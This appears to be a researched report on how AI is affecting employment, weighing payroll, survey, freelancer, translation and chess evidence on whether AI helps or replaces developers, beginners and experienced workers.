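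Over-hiring explains the fall in postings in 2022 and 2023 well, but the later shortfall less well. Its effects should fade as staff leave, yet the gap between coders and their colleagues widened in mid-2024. Laura Ullrich of Indeed, quoted by CIO Dive, blames weak technology hiring in late 2025 partly on earlier overstaffing and partly on more recent AI adoption.

A tax change may also have contributed. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction of research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years. A company with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developer pay made no profit, but it could deduct at most $200,000 of that pay in the first year, so it owed tax on at least $800,000. Studies disagree on whether the rule reduced research spending. Crane and Soto also find a slowdown in industries with fewer coders, where the tax change should matter less.

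Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025, which could also have contributed to the recovery in postings. Pallás found no serious study of the tax change's effect on hiring.

The boom in AI investment has the opposite effect, because building AI systems takes developers. Crane and Soto think this effect is too small to matter much. They estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ fewer than 15,000 people. Even six times that number, to allow for start-ups and AI groups at other large companies, would be less than 2 percent of American coders.

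But the 2 percent is a share of all coders, and the number of coders has grown by only about 1 percent a year. Three years of such growth would add 180,000 coding jobs, and six times 15,000 is 90,000 people, about half that number. Some of the 90,000 aren't coders, and some had their jobs before ChatGPT, so their true share of the growth is smaller. Still, AI companies could account for a noticeable part of it, and some of those jobs might disappear if investment in AI fell.

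Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Some of these jobs involve building AI systems, and others involve using AI to write ordinary software. Only demand for the second kind would suggest that AI makes the typical developer more valuable.

Firms may also have slowed hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Crane and Soto note that dismissing people is expensive, so a firm that expects AI to replace some of its developers soon may stop hiring before the technology has saved it any work. If managers then found that they still needed developers, they would start hiring again, and postings would rebound even if AI had not raised demand above its earlier level.

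The evidence that AI has affected developers' jobs is therefore suggestive at best. Higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom explain much of the fall in 2022 and 2023. AI is a more plausible cause of the shortfall that began in 2024. It may also have helped postings recover later, though the change in tax law and investment in AI companies could also have helped.

### Official projections

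In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics still projected that the number of software developers would rise by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, compared with about 3 percent for all occupations. It expects demand to come from AI, robotics, connected devices and computer security.

The previous projection, for 2024 to 2034, was for 16 percent growth. The Bureau now expects about 1.89 million developers in 2035, fewer than the 1.96 million it had expected for 2034.

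The Bureau projects 106,100 openings a year for developers, quality assurance analysts and testers together, but it expects the number of jobs to grow by only about 18,500 a year. More than four in five openings therefore depend on employers replacing people who retire or change occupation. If firms used AI instead of filling those vacancies, newcomers would find far fewer openings than projected.

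The projection is also weak evidence that AI will keep helping developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology and productivity will advance as they have in the past, and the Bureau adjusts for new technologies only when it has convincing evidence of a lasting change. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before. The projection therefore rests on the assumption that AI will resemble earlier software tools, which is the point in dispute.

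### Telling lasting help from help that comes before replacement

Demand for developers is rising today, as we would expect whether AI keeps helping them or later replaces them. If software output grows by 12 percent a year and output per developer by 6 percent, close to what Bessen's figures imply since 2022, there will be 18 percent more developers after three years. The table shows three ways the next three years could go, with every figure starting at 100.

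| | After 3 years | After 6 years, if growth continues | After 6 years, if demand is nearly satisfied | After 6 years, if AI makes half of all software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 140 | 197 | 149 | 197 |
| Output per developer | 119 | 142 | 142 | 284 |
| Developers | 118 | 139 | 105 | 70 |

The first three years are identical in every case, so even careful measurement of those years could not show which case would follow. If customers come to have most of the software they want, output growth slows to 2 percent a year and employment falls, even though developers still help make all of it. If AI starts making software alone, output keeps growing, but employers need developers for only half of it.

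We would learn more from output and employment together than from employment alone. If employment fell while output growth slowed, that would suggest demand for software was running out, as it did for cotton cloth. If output instead kept growing quickly as employment fell, with a jump in output per developer, that would suggest AI was replacing developers.

The best evidence for lasting help would be several years in which output per developer grew much faster than 6 percent and employment still rose, including at firms that don't build AI. That would be a much harder test of demand than the years up to 2025 provided. But it wouldn't show what happens if AI learns to do the rest of the job. Bessen expects jobs to keep growing in the near future because people still have to design new products and check that the software does what the design requires. It would help to know how much time developers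 spend on design and checking for each piece of software, and how often firms release software that no developer has checked. Developers remain necessary if those hours per product hold steady while coding takes less time, but they are becoming less necessary if firms increasingly release unchecked software and it works well.

Pay is harder to interpret. If pay and employment rise together while newcomers enter freely, employers probably want more developers. But pay can also rise because students avoid an occupation they expect to disappear, and the increase could then be an obsolescence rent.

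Official output figures may also be slow to show replacement. Statisticians usually value the software that a firm writes for its own use at what it cost to write. If AI wrote this software almost for free, little of it would appear in measured output. Output growth would seem to slow, and replacement could look like a fall in demand for software.

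## Which workers gain and lose within the same occupation

An occupation can grow while fewer beginners enter it. If AI helps experienced workers but replaces beginners, the two effects partly cancel out in total employment, so only data that separate workers by age or seniority can show them.

### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study updated in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. The main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The researchers divide occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and compare how employment has changed in each group, at each age, since ChatGPT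 came out in November 2022.

Across all ages, they find no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations.

Since 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would now employ 110 young people for every 100 they employed in 2022. They employ 89, which is 19 percent fewer. There is no such gap among experienced workers aged 35 to 49, whose employment in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 percent.

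The gap among young workers has widened steadily. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a gap of 13 percent, but it used a different method, which adjusted for changes at each firm. By the current method, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025.

Fewer young people are getting jobs that are highly exposed to AI, but those who have them aren't losing them more often. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the drop has been at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

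How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies requests to its model Claude as automation, where the user hands over a task, or complementary use, where the user works on it with the model. In occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for 22- to 25-year-olds, 4 points lower for 26- to 30-year-olds, and hardly different for workers over 50. Where complementary use was one standard deviation more common, employment growth was about 2 points higher for workers in their forties. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI replaces beginners while helping more experienced workers, but the positive effect is much smaller than the negative one.

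Pay has changed much less than employment. Starting salaries for young workers show no clear relation to AI exposure. Weaker demand for beginners would normally lower their pay, but salaries often adjust slowly, and the data leave out bonuses and shares.

### What a gap of 19 percent means

The 19 percent gap includes both jobs that disappeared and growth that didn't happen, so it doesn't mean that AI destroyed 19 percent of these jobs. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 were in the rest. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47. If the exposed jobs had grown by 10 percent like the rest, there would have been 63 of them, 12 more than there were. Half of those 12 are jobs that existed in 2022 and have gone, and the other half are jobs that were never added.

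The comparison also counts people twice when they choose a different occupation. Suppose that four of the 57 had become electricians instead of programmers, and nothing else had changed. Employment would be 7 percent lower in exposed jobs and 9 percent higher in other jobs, a gap of 15 percent, even though everyone would still have a job. In the real data, total employment of young workers fell by about 2 percent while employment grew in every older group, so growth in other jobs didn't fully make up for the losses.

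A gap can even appear when young workers in exposed jobs haven't declined in number at all. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in the US government's monthly household survey. They compared January to October 2022 with July 2025 to September 2026:

| Change in employment | Most exposed fifth of occupations | Other occupations |
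|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25 | No change | Up 8% |
| Ages 30–49 | Up 9% | Up 4% |

Young workers in exposed jobs fell about 7 percent behind other young workers, while older workers in exposed jobs moved about 5 percent ahead of other older workers. The combined gap is 12 percent, and about two fifths of it comes from older workers' relative gains. But when Meng and Chen give equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month, the gap shrinks to 2 percent and could be due to chance.

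The ADP sample also differs from the country as a whole. In ADP's records, young workers' employment growth between 2022 and 2024 was 13 percentage points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The difference was only 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is designed to represent the whole country. The two sources show similar differences in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, but not in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of this discrepancy. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 19 percent figure to all young Americans, though it may be about right for private-sector office work.

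### Timing and interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that higher interest rates explain the pattern better than AI does. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Among young software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the fall in employment that the Stanford study first reported had happened by June 2023. Few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot by then. Even in late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within the next six months.

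They also show that a general hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young. Imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If firms hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter because no new 22-year-olds replace the workers who turn 26. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

Job advertisements support this explanation. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022, and that junior vacancies stabilised sooner. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, we would expect junior vacancies to have fallen further than senior ones. But their data end in August 2025 and do not cover most of the year in which the payroll gap grew from 15 to 19 percent.

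Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reach a similar conclusion from unemployment insurance claims. The risk of claiming began to rise in AI-exposed occupations in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. It followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate so closely that, after accounting for the rate, they found no significant additional effect of AI exposure in the period after the release. These claims largely miss graduates who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to start in exposed jobs, and the difference appeared before late 2022.

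Another of their findings does not fit well with the theory that AI replaces textbook knowledge. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses had covered more of the skills that language models can perform found their first job sooner. Those who entered highly exposed occupations also earned more, though the pay figures are estimates.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity hardly changes their results. But their measure of it comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected software and finance, which is the Google economists' concern.

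Their reply to the claim that technology firms had simply hired too many people is stronger. Excluding computer occupations leaves the gap almost unchanged, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

They also concede part of the argument about timing. When they compare workers within the same firms, the decline among young workers becomes significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. Those estimates also became more sensitive to the choice of method after the researchers improved their data in 2026.

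The end of the pandemic boom can't explain the later decline either. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 percentage points during the pandemic and returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. It has since fallen another 17 points, and it kept falling after interest rates peaked.

The household survey also points to a late effect. Meng and Chen find a gap of only about 2 percent between ChatGPT's release and June 2025, and 12 percent after that. Their data differ from ADP's on when the gap opened, but interest rates had peaked well before most of this gap appeared. The critics have a good case for 2022 and 2023 and a weaker one for 2025 and 2026.

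### Education, remote work and weak hiring

Exposed occupations differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test some of these differences by comparing occupations that are similar in other respects. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, at firms that have been in the data since 2018.

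| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

The last figure is no longer statistically significant, and adjusting for education accounts for most of the reduction. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figures are closer to the effect of AI. But if AI is good at the kind of work people learn to do at university, adjusting for education removes part of that effect. The data can't show which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

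Some evidence suggests that education is not the only cause. Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, employment of young people also fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed.

Another explanation is that beginners suffer whenever firms hire little, even if they also dismiss few people. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management blames this kind of labour market for the difficulties of new entrants. Meng and Chen tested the idea by looking at earlier recessions. They used data on industries instead of occupations, comparing 22- to 24-year-olds with 35- to 44-year-olds in 21 states:

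| Period | Young workers in exposed industries | Older workers in exposed industries | Gap, relative to other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | Down 10% | Down 7% | 15% |
| 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | Down 23% | Down 7% | 18% |
| 2022 to late 2025 | Down 13% | Up 2% | 16% |

A gap of this size can therefore open without generative AI. This time, however, older workers in exposed industries haven't lost jobs, although the 2 percent rise in their employment is small enough to be chance. Employment in other industries grew for both age groups, whereas it fell for both after 2008. The present gap is therefore harder to attribute to a general slump, but the comparison doesn't show that AI caused it.

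### Firms that use AI, and evidence from other countries

If AI is reducing junior hiring, the drop should be largest at firms that use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied the CVs of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its business. After adoption, junior employment at these firms fell sharply relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, while senior employment hardly changed. But firms don't adopt AI at random, and those already reorganising to run with fewer juniors may be more likely to invest in it.

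In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no such connection. Iscenko and Curto Millet describe their results as showing that employment of young workers declined there too, but not because of AI adoption. Swedish results are closer to the American ones. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports on a study of Sweden's entire workforce up to June 2025. Within the same employer, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6.5 percent in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. The researchers attribute the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. Meng and Chen add that Swedish employers have legal reasons to protect long-serving staff, which could concentrate losses among the young whatever the cause.

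In France, the change is mostly in who gets hired. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Among 21- to 29-year-olds, it fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The difference is smaller for older workers.

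French firms that use AI intensively don't employ significantly more or fewer people than other firms, and fewer of their contracts are ending. Suppose a company of 100 people normally hires 20 a year and loses 20. If both figures drop to 15, it still employs 100 people, but a quarter of the openings have disappeared. An Irish government report described by Gizmodo also found that AI had affected hiring more than it had displaced existing workers.

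Canada's experience suggests caution about blaming AI for every fall in youth hiring. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a Statistics Canada study found no clear connection between AI and the decline. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. French hiring fell in the least exposed occupations too, but by much less. A weak economy can reduce youth hiring everywhere while AI reduces it further in some occupations, so comparing occupations is a better way to judge AI's effect than looking at the total.

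### Whether experienced workers gain

It is easier to show that beginners are doing badly than that AI is making experienced workers more valuable. Experienced workers can keep their jobs simply because firms find it cheaper to stop hiring than to dismiss people.

Wages are a better test. Davis compared wage growth since late 2022 in 205 occupations and found no overall relation to AI exposure. He then accounted for each occupation's experience premium, the extra pay that experienced workers earn over beginners. The premium is 40 percent in the median occupation, under 10 percent for fast-food cooks, and over 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts.

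| Experience premium | Change in wage growth when AI exposure is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 points lower |
| 40% (the median) | 0.05 points lower, indistinguishable from zero |
| High (90th percentile) | 0.2 points higher |

This fits the idea that AI helps workers whose experience matters and competes with those whose experience doesn't, but the effects are small. Across all 205 occupations, wage growth was about 2.2 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend. The comparison is also between occupations, so it doesn't show that senior lawyers gained while junior ones lost.

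In computer systems design, weekly wages have grown by 16.7 percent since late 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationally, while employment has fallen by 5 percent. Some of the wage growth may only reflect a smaller share of junior workers. Suppose a firm has 50 juniors earning $1,000 a week and 50 seniors earning $2,000. If it stops replacing juniors until 30 are left, average pay rises from $1,500 to $1,625, or 8 percent.

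Tracking the same people over time avoids this problem, and the results are less favourable. Among workers who stayed with the same employer, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for older new hires grew slightly faster in those jobs. Employers may be competing for experienced staff from outside without giving their existing staff larger raises, but both differences are small.

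Recent vacancies suggest a shift towards senior staff, at least in software. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in American developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Other roles made up the rest, so demand for less senior developers also grew. The size of the shift depends on what share of postings was senior at the start. If half of 100 postings were senior and the total rose by 15, senior postings would have grown by about 21 percent and the rest by about 9 percent. If 71 of the 100 were already senior, both would have grown at the same rate.

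The evidence for gains among experienced workers is weaker than the evidence for losses among beginners. Employment of experienced workers has held up, and there are some signs of rising demand for them, but their pay has not risen much.

### Whether the losses will move up the career ladder

AI may replace beginners first and their more experienced colleagues later, as it improves. Alternatively, the two groups may do different kinds of work. Firms often give beginners standard tasks that are easy to check, and rely on senior staff to take responsibility, maintain client relationships and apply tacit knowledge from practice. If AI can't take over the senior work, the losses should not spread far beyond beginners.

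So far, the payroll data look more like the second case. Among workers over 30, employment has grown at close to the same rate in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, even though AI has progressed from answering questions to carrying out long projects. But employment changes slowly when firms avoid dismissing people, and the most capable systems are very new. If AI became able to do much of a senior analyst's job this year, a firm might take several years to reduce its senior staff.

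In the household survey, Meng and Chen find a gap of about 12 percent for 22- to 25-year-olds, 8 percent for 26- to 29-year-olds and almost nothing for 30- to 34-year-olds. The apparent gap among people in their late twenties could mean that replacement is beginning to reach older workers, or that the beginners whom firms didn't hire in 2023 are now missing from this age group.

Age groups can be misleading. Suppose an occupation used to hire 100 people a year, all aged 22, and now hires 80. Nobody leaves before 35, and AI never replaces anyone who already has a job.

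| Years since hiring fell | Ages 22–25 | Ages 26–30 | Ages 31–34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Down 20% | No change | No change |
| 8 | Down 20% | Down 16% | No change |
| 12 | Down 20% | Down 20% | Down 15% |

Job losses appear to spread to more experienced workers only because the smaller group of recent beginners is getting older. By around 2030, we should expect a gap among workers in their late twenties even if AI still does only beginners' tasks, unless firms hire people from other occupations to fill it.

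Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to distinguish the two cases. If those who entered exposed occupations before 2022 stay in them as long as earlier generations did, the smaller intake is the more likely explanation. If they begin to leave more often and find it harder to get similar jobs elsewhere, replacement is probably spreading to more experienced workers. A drop in outside hiring of experienced workers may be an earlier sign, because a firm can cut hiring without dismissing anyone. The Stanford researchers update their main results every month, so a fall in exposed employment among people in their forties would show up quickly. The smaller intake since 2022 could not explain such a fall, because the workers who entered since then will still be too young to be in that age group.

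Even that would not prove that AI was responsible. Meng and Chen call for records of recruitment, replacement and dismissals that researchers can link to a firm's earlier use of AI. With these, researchers could check whether firms that give AI more senior tasks then hire fewer senior people, while similar firms that don't use it this way keep hiring them as before. A recovery in general hiring would also help identify the cause. If young workers in exposed jobs caught up with their peers as soon as hiring picked up, weak hiring would look like the main cause. If they stayed behind while everyone else recovered, AI would be a more likely cause.

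Pay data could also help to separate the two cases if it included bonuses and shares. However, senior pay could rise simply because a few years of hiring fewer beginners had left fewer people with experience.

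## How long the period of help lasts in skilled work

Experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have mostly kept their jobs since 2022, but forecasts of how long this will last range from a few years to several decades. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, divides the forecasters into the alarmed, the patient and the excited.

### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

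People alarmed about AI expect it to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. For replacement on this scale, AI must be able to do nearly all the tasks in most office professions, and employers must prefer it to staff. The alarmed expect AI to keep improving because companies are spending huge sums on computing power and because AI may speed up AI research itself. They expect employers to adopt it because skilled work is expensive, with top professionals in fields such as law often billing more than $1,000 an hour. They also doubt that new jobs will appear fast enough, because AI is improving over years rather than decades and affects many occupations at once.

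The patient group expects the same changes to take several decades. It includes the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet. They found that nearly two years of rapid progress in ability brought only modest gains in reliability. Others in the group point out that a model doesn't learn from each day's work as a new employee does. Organisations also change slowly. Factories, for example, took more than forty years to reorganise around electric power. Tawil notes that many in this group still expect customer service jobs to decline significantly within fifteen years.

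Optimists expect AI to create more work than it removes. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks markets will make this happen on their own, while David Autor thinks it could happen if people use AI well. They argue that workers will spend the time they save on tasks only people can do, and that customers will spend the money they save on other services. Cheap software and legal advice may also help people start companies that hire. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018. Their employment rose by 23 percent because they used the machines to make new products instead of replacing workers. AI may not have the same effect, because a welding machine still needs someone to load it, while an AI system that can do a whole office job may not need a worker.

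These forecasts could also come true one after another. Tawil suggests that adoption may be slow at first, as the patient expect, until a research breakthrough removes the main obstacles and abruptly brings about what the alarmed fear or the excited hope for. We would therefore learn little from a few calm years about which group is right. We may learn more from cases in which machines have already caught up with skilled people.

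### How long people could help chess computers

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov played the first serious match in which both players could consult a computer. "Freestyle" tournaments followed, in which people could use any programs they liked.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan, compares human-computer teams in eight freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008 with computers playing alone in the same years. Regan used a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate all the games. The two samples were about the same size, but the teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's preferred moves. However, the teams' errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors. The humans probably did contribute, but less than the first figure suggests.

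In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen explains how the human helped, for example by noticing where two programs disagreed and having both analyze further. As the programs improved, serious disagreements became harder to find, and people became worse at judging which program to trust.

In chess, people could improve on a computer's play for more years in longer games. In games lasting a minute or less, they had stopped adding anything well before 2013. At 90 minutes a game, the best human-computer teams still beat computers playing alone around 2008, but by 2013 some players doubted that they could. In 2017 a program playing alone won a freestyle tournament, and the best team came third.

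People remained useful longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. After the AI program AlphaZero had beaten the top conventional engine, ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* still described the human-computer team as the strongest player on the planet. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls winning a 2017 game with a prepared move that earlier players and programs had missed. He says such wins became very rare once neural-network engines arrived.

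Edwards won the world correspondence championship that ran from 2020 to 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), he spent thousands of hours trying to win another game, which ended in a draw. Excluding the games of a player who forfeited nearly all of his, the final had one ordinary win in 120 games. The first 55 results in the next final were all draws, according to a post on a computer chess forum, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023).

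The draws show that extra human effort hardly ever wins games any more, but they don't prove that people add nothing, because both sides have strong engines and near-perfect play probably leads to a draw anyway. After Deep Blue's victory, people could still improve on computers for roughly 15 years at tournament speed and 25 years in correspondence chess. Towards the end, they needed far more time to make a much smaller difference, so an employer would have stopped paying for that time long before the difference reached zero.

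A reader of a LessWrong post by avturchin objected that one can't generalise to other work from chess, a game with limited options and full information. The essayist Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had made that generalisation while human-computer teams were still winning. The more important difference is that chess is a single task. When AI takes over legal research, a lawyer can spend more time with clients, but a chess player has no other task to move to. Chess therefore shows how long people can improve a machine's work on one task, and a job may last much longer than that.

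### An early study of freelancers

In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) looked for the point at which AI stops helping freelancers on a large online platform and starts replacing them. They call this an "inflection point" and the time before it a "honeymoon phase".

In their model, AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in a typical job. This lowers the freelancer's cost of doing the job, which would be *c* without AI. But it also means that more clients can use AI instead of hiring anyone, so S, the highest price that any client would pay a freelancer, falls as well. With a fixed number of freelancers competing, the number of jobs each one does depends on the gap between the two:

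jobs per freelancer ∝ S(a) − (1 − a)c

In this invented example, a job costs the freelancer $40 without AI, and S falls slowly at first and then faster:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest price a client would pay | Freelancer's cost | Gap | Jobs per freelancer (index) | Profit per freelancer (index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $40 | $60 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | $95 | $30 | $65 | 108 | 117 |
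| 50% | $80 | $20 | $60 | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | $55 | $10 | $45 | 75 | 56 |
| 100% | $20 | $0 | $20 | 33 | 11 |

In the model, freelancers gain until AI can do a quarter of the tasks, because their costs fall faster than clients' willingness to pay. After that, every further improvement in AI hurts them. This turning point follows from the assumption that clients leave slowly at first and then quickly. If clients left at a constant rate, freelancers would either gain throughout or lose throughout. The model therefore explains how the period of gains could end, but data are needed to establish whether it does.

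Qiao and colleagues compared freelancers' work in the months before ChatGPT's release with their work from January to October 2023. Freelancers in construction design, a field that ChatGPT hardly affected, served as the control group. Translators took on 9.0 percent fewer jobs and earned 29.7 percent less, while web developers took on 6.4 percent more jobs and earned 66.5 percent more. The researchers conclude that AI had passed the inflection point in translation but not in web development.

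The earnings figures are less reliable than the job counts. The freelancers had no new job in about four out of five months, and the researchers measured earnings on a logarithmic scale, which makes going from nothing to a small job look like a very large rise. With a comparison group built another way, the translators' loss shrinks to about 15 percent and the web developers' gain to about 23 percent.

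The evidence would be stronger if the same freelancers gained first and lost later. Qiao and colleagues report this pattern in customer service, legal, accounting and IT work after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. However, none of the later losses is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and even at face value they cancel only part of the earlier gains. The study therefore shows that AI affected two occupations in opposite ways at the same time, but it gives little evidence that any occupation went from gains to losses.

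Experienced translators also seemed more likely to leave the market than less experienced ones, which gives experienced workers a reason not to assume that their experience will protect them.

### Writing, web development and customer support since 2023

Later research confirms the losses in writing and translation but casts doubt on the gains in web development. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which demand for freelance writing fell by 30 percent after ChatGPT's release, relative to work involving more manual tasks. Demand for software and web development fell by 21 percent.

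Both results could be right. Qiao and colleagues followed freelancers who were already working before ChatGPT came out, and they could not count all the jobs in web development because the platform's data was limited. Established developers may have won more work while the total number of jobs shrank and newcomers lost out. Teutloff and colleagues, whose research is summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found a similar pattern in work that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, where demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Demand for writing and translation also fell, most of all for short jobs.

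The most recent figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, both of which have a commercial interest in the subject. From early 2023 to early 2025, job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Over the following year, content writing's share of all posts fell by almost a third, from 1.84 to 1.27 percent.

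Web development's share of all Upwork posts fell by 1.98 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest drop of any category. We would expect this if AI had passed the inflection point in web development since the early study. But mobile development had the largest gain, 2.27 points, so clients may have been ordering apps instead of websites. If so, many web developers could have switched to mobile development.

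Chin and colleagues also found signs of growing demand. Fixed-price projects involving AI had budgets 52 percent higher than other projects in the same type of work and month. Hourly AI contracts paid only about 1.5 percent more per hour, but freelancers worked 41 percent more hours on them. AI projects thus seem to be larger.

The evidence on customer support is thinner, and so far nobody can date a turning point in this work. Its share of Upwork posts rose by 0.11 percentage points to 1.23 percent, which gives no sign of replacement, but most support staff work for an employer or an outsourcing company instead of finding clients on a freelance platform. American payroll data show falling employment among young customer service workers, but much of that fall came before most firms could have reorganised around AI.

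### Translation and the slow effect of good machines

Translation has the longest record, going back to the launch of Google Translate in 2006. Michigan Public (2024) reported in June that translators' jobs still had not collapsed, even though machine translation between major languages had been very good for quite a while.

Translators were probably still losing work to machine translation. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010. Where people used it more, translators had fewer jobs. Demand for foreign language skills in other occupations also fell. Meanwhile, they report for Convoco, the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That growth, though only about 1 percent a year, helps explain why the losses were easy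 to miss.

The number of American translators has fallen markedly over the last five years, and their share of total employment is almost 20 percent below its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. Some linguists have moved into related work. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes technology-related employment in the language industry as quite healthy, with a growing range of roles.

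About 15 years passed between the launch of Google Translate and a clear fall in the number of translators. During those years, machine translation was already reducing demand for translators in the places that used it most, so not all of that time counts as a period of help.

### One researcher's attempt to automate a job

Standard tests give very different results on how close AI is to doing whole jobs. In March 2026, experts judged GPT-5.4's work to be as good as or better than a professional's on 83 percent of the tasks in GDPval, up from 47.6 percent for the best model tested when the benchmark came out in September 2025. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take a person several days, the best AI matched the human standard only 4.17 percent of the time. Both figures predate the GPT-6 models, but they still show that doing well on separate, clearly described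 tasks is different from completing a long project.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how a researcher at the group, which studies AI progress, tested AI agents on three tasks from the researcher's own work. In February 2026, the researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get the agents to do each task. An attempt counted as a success only if the researcher would use the result.

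| Task | Result in February 2026 | Forecast chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website of an economic model | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Still so many small errors after about forty comments that rewriting was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
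| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The third task takes the researcher about two hours of tedious work and little expertise, but the agents did very badly at it. A task's difficulty for people did not reliably predict how soon AI could do it.

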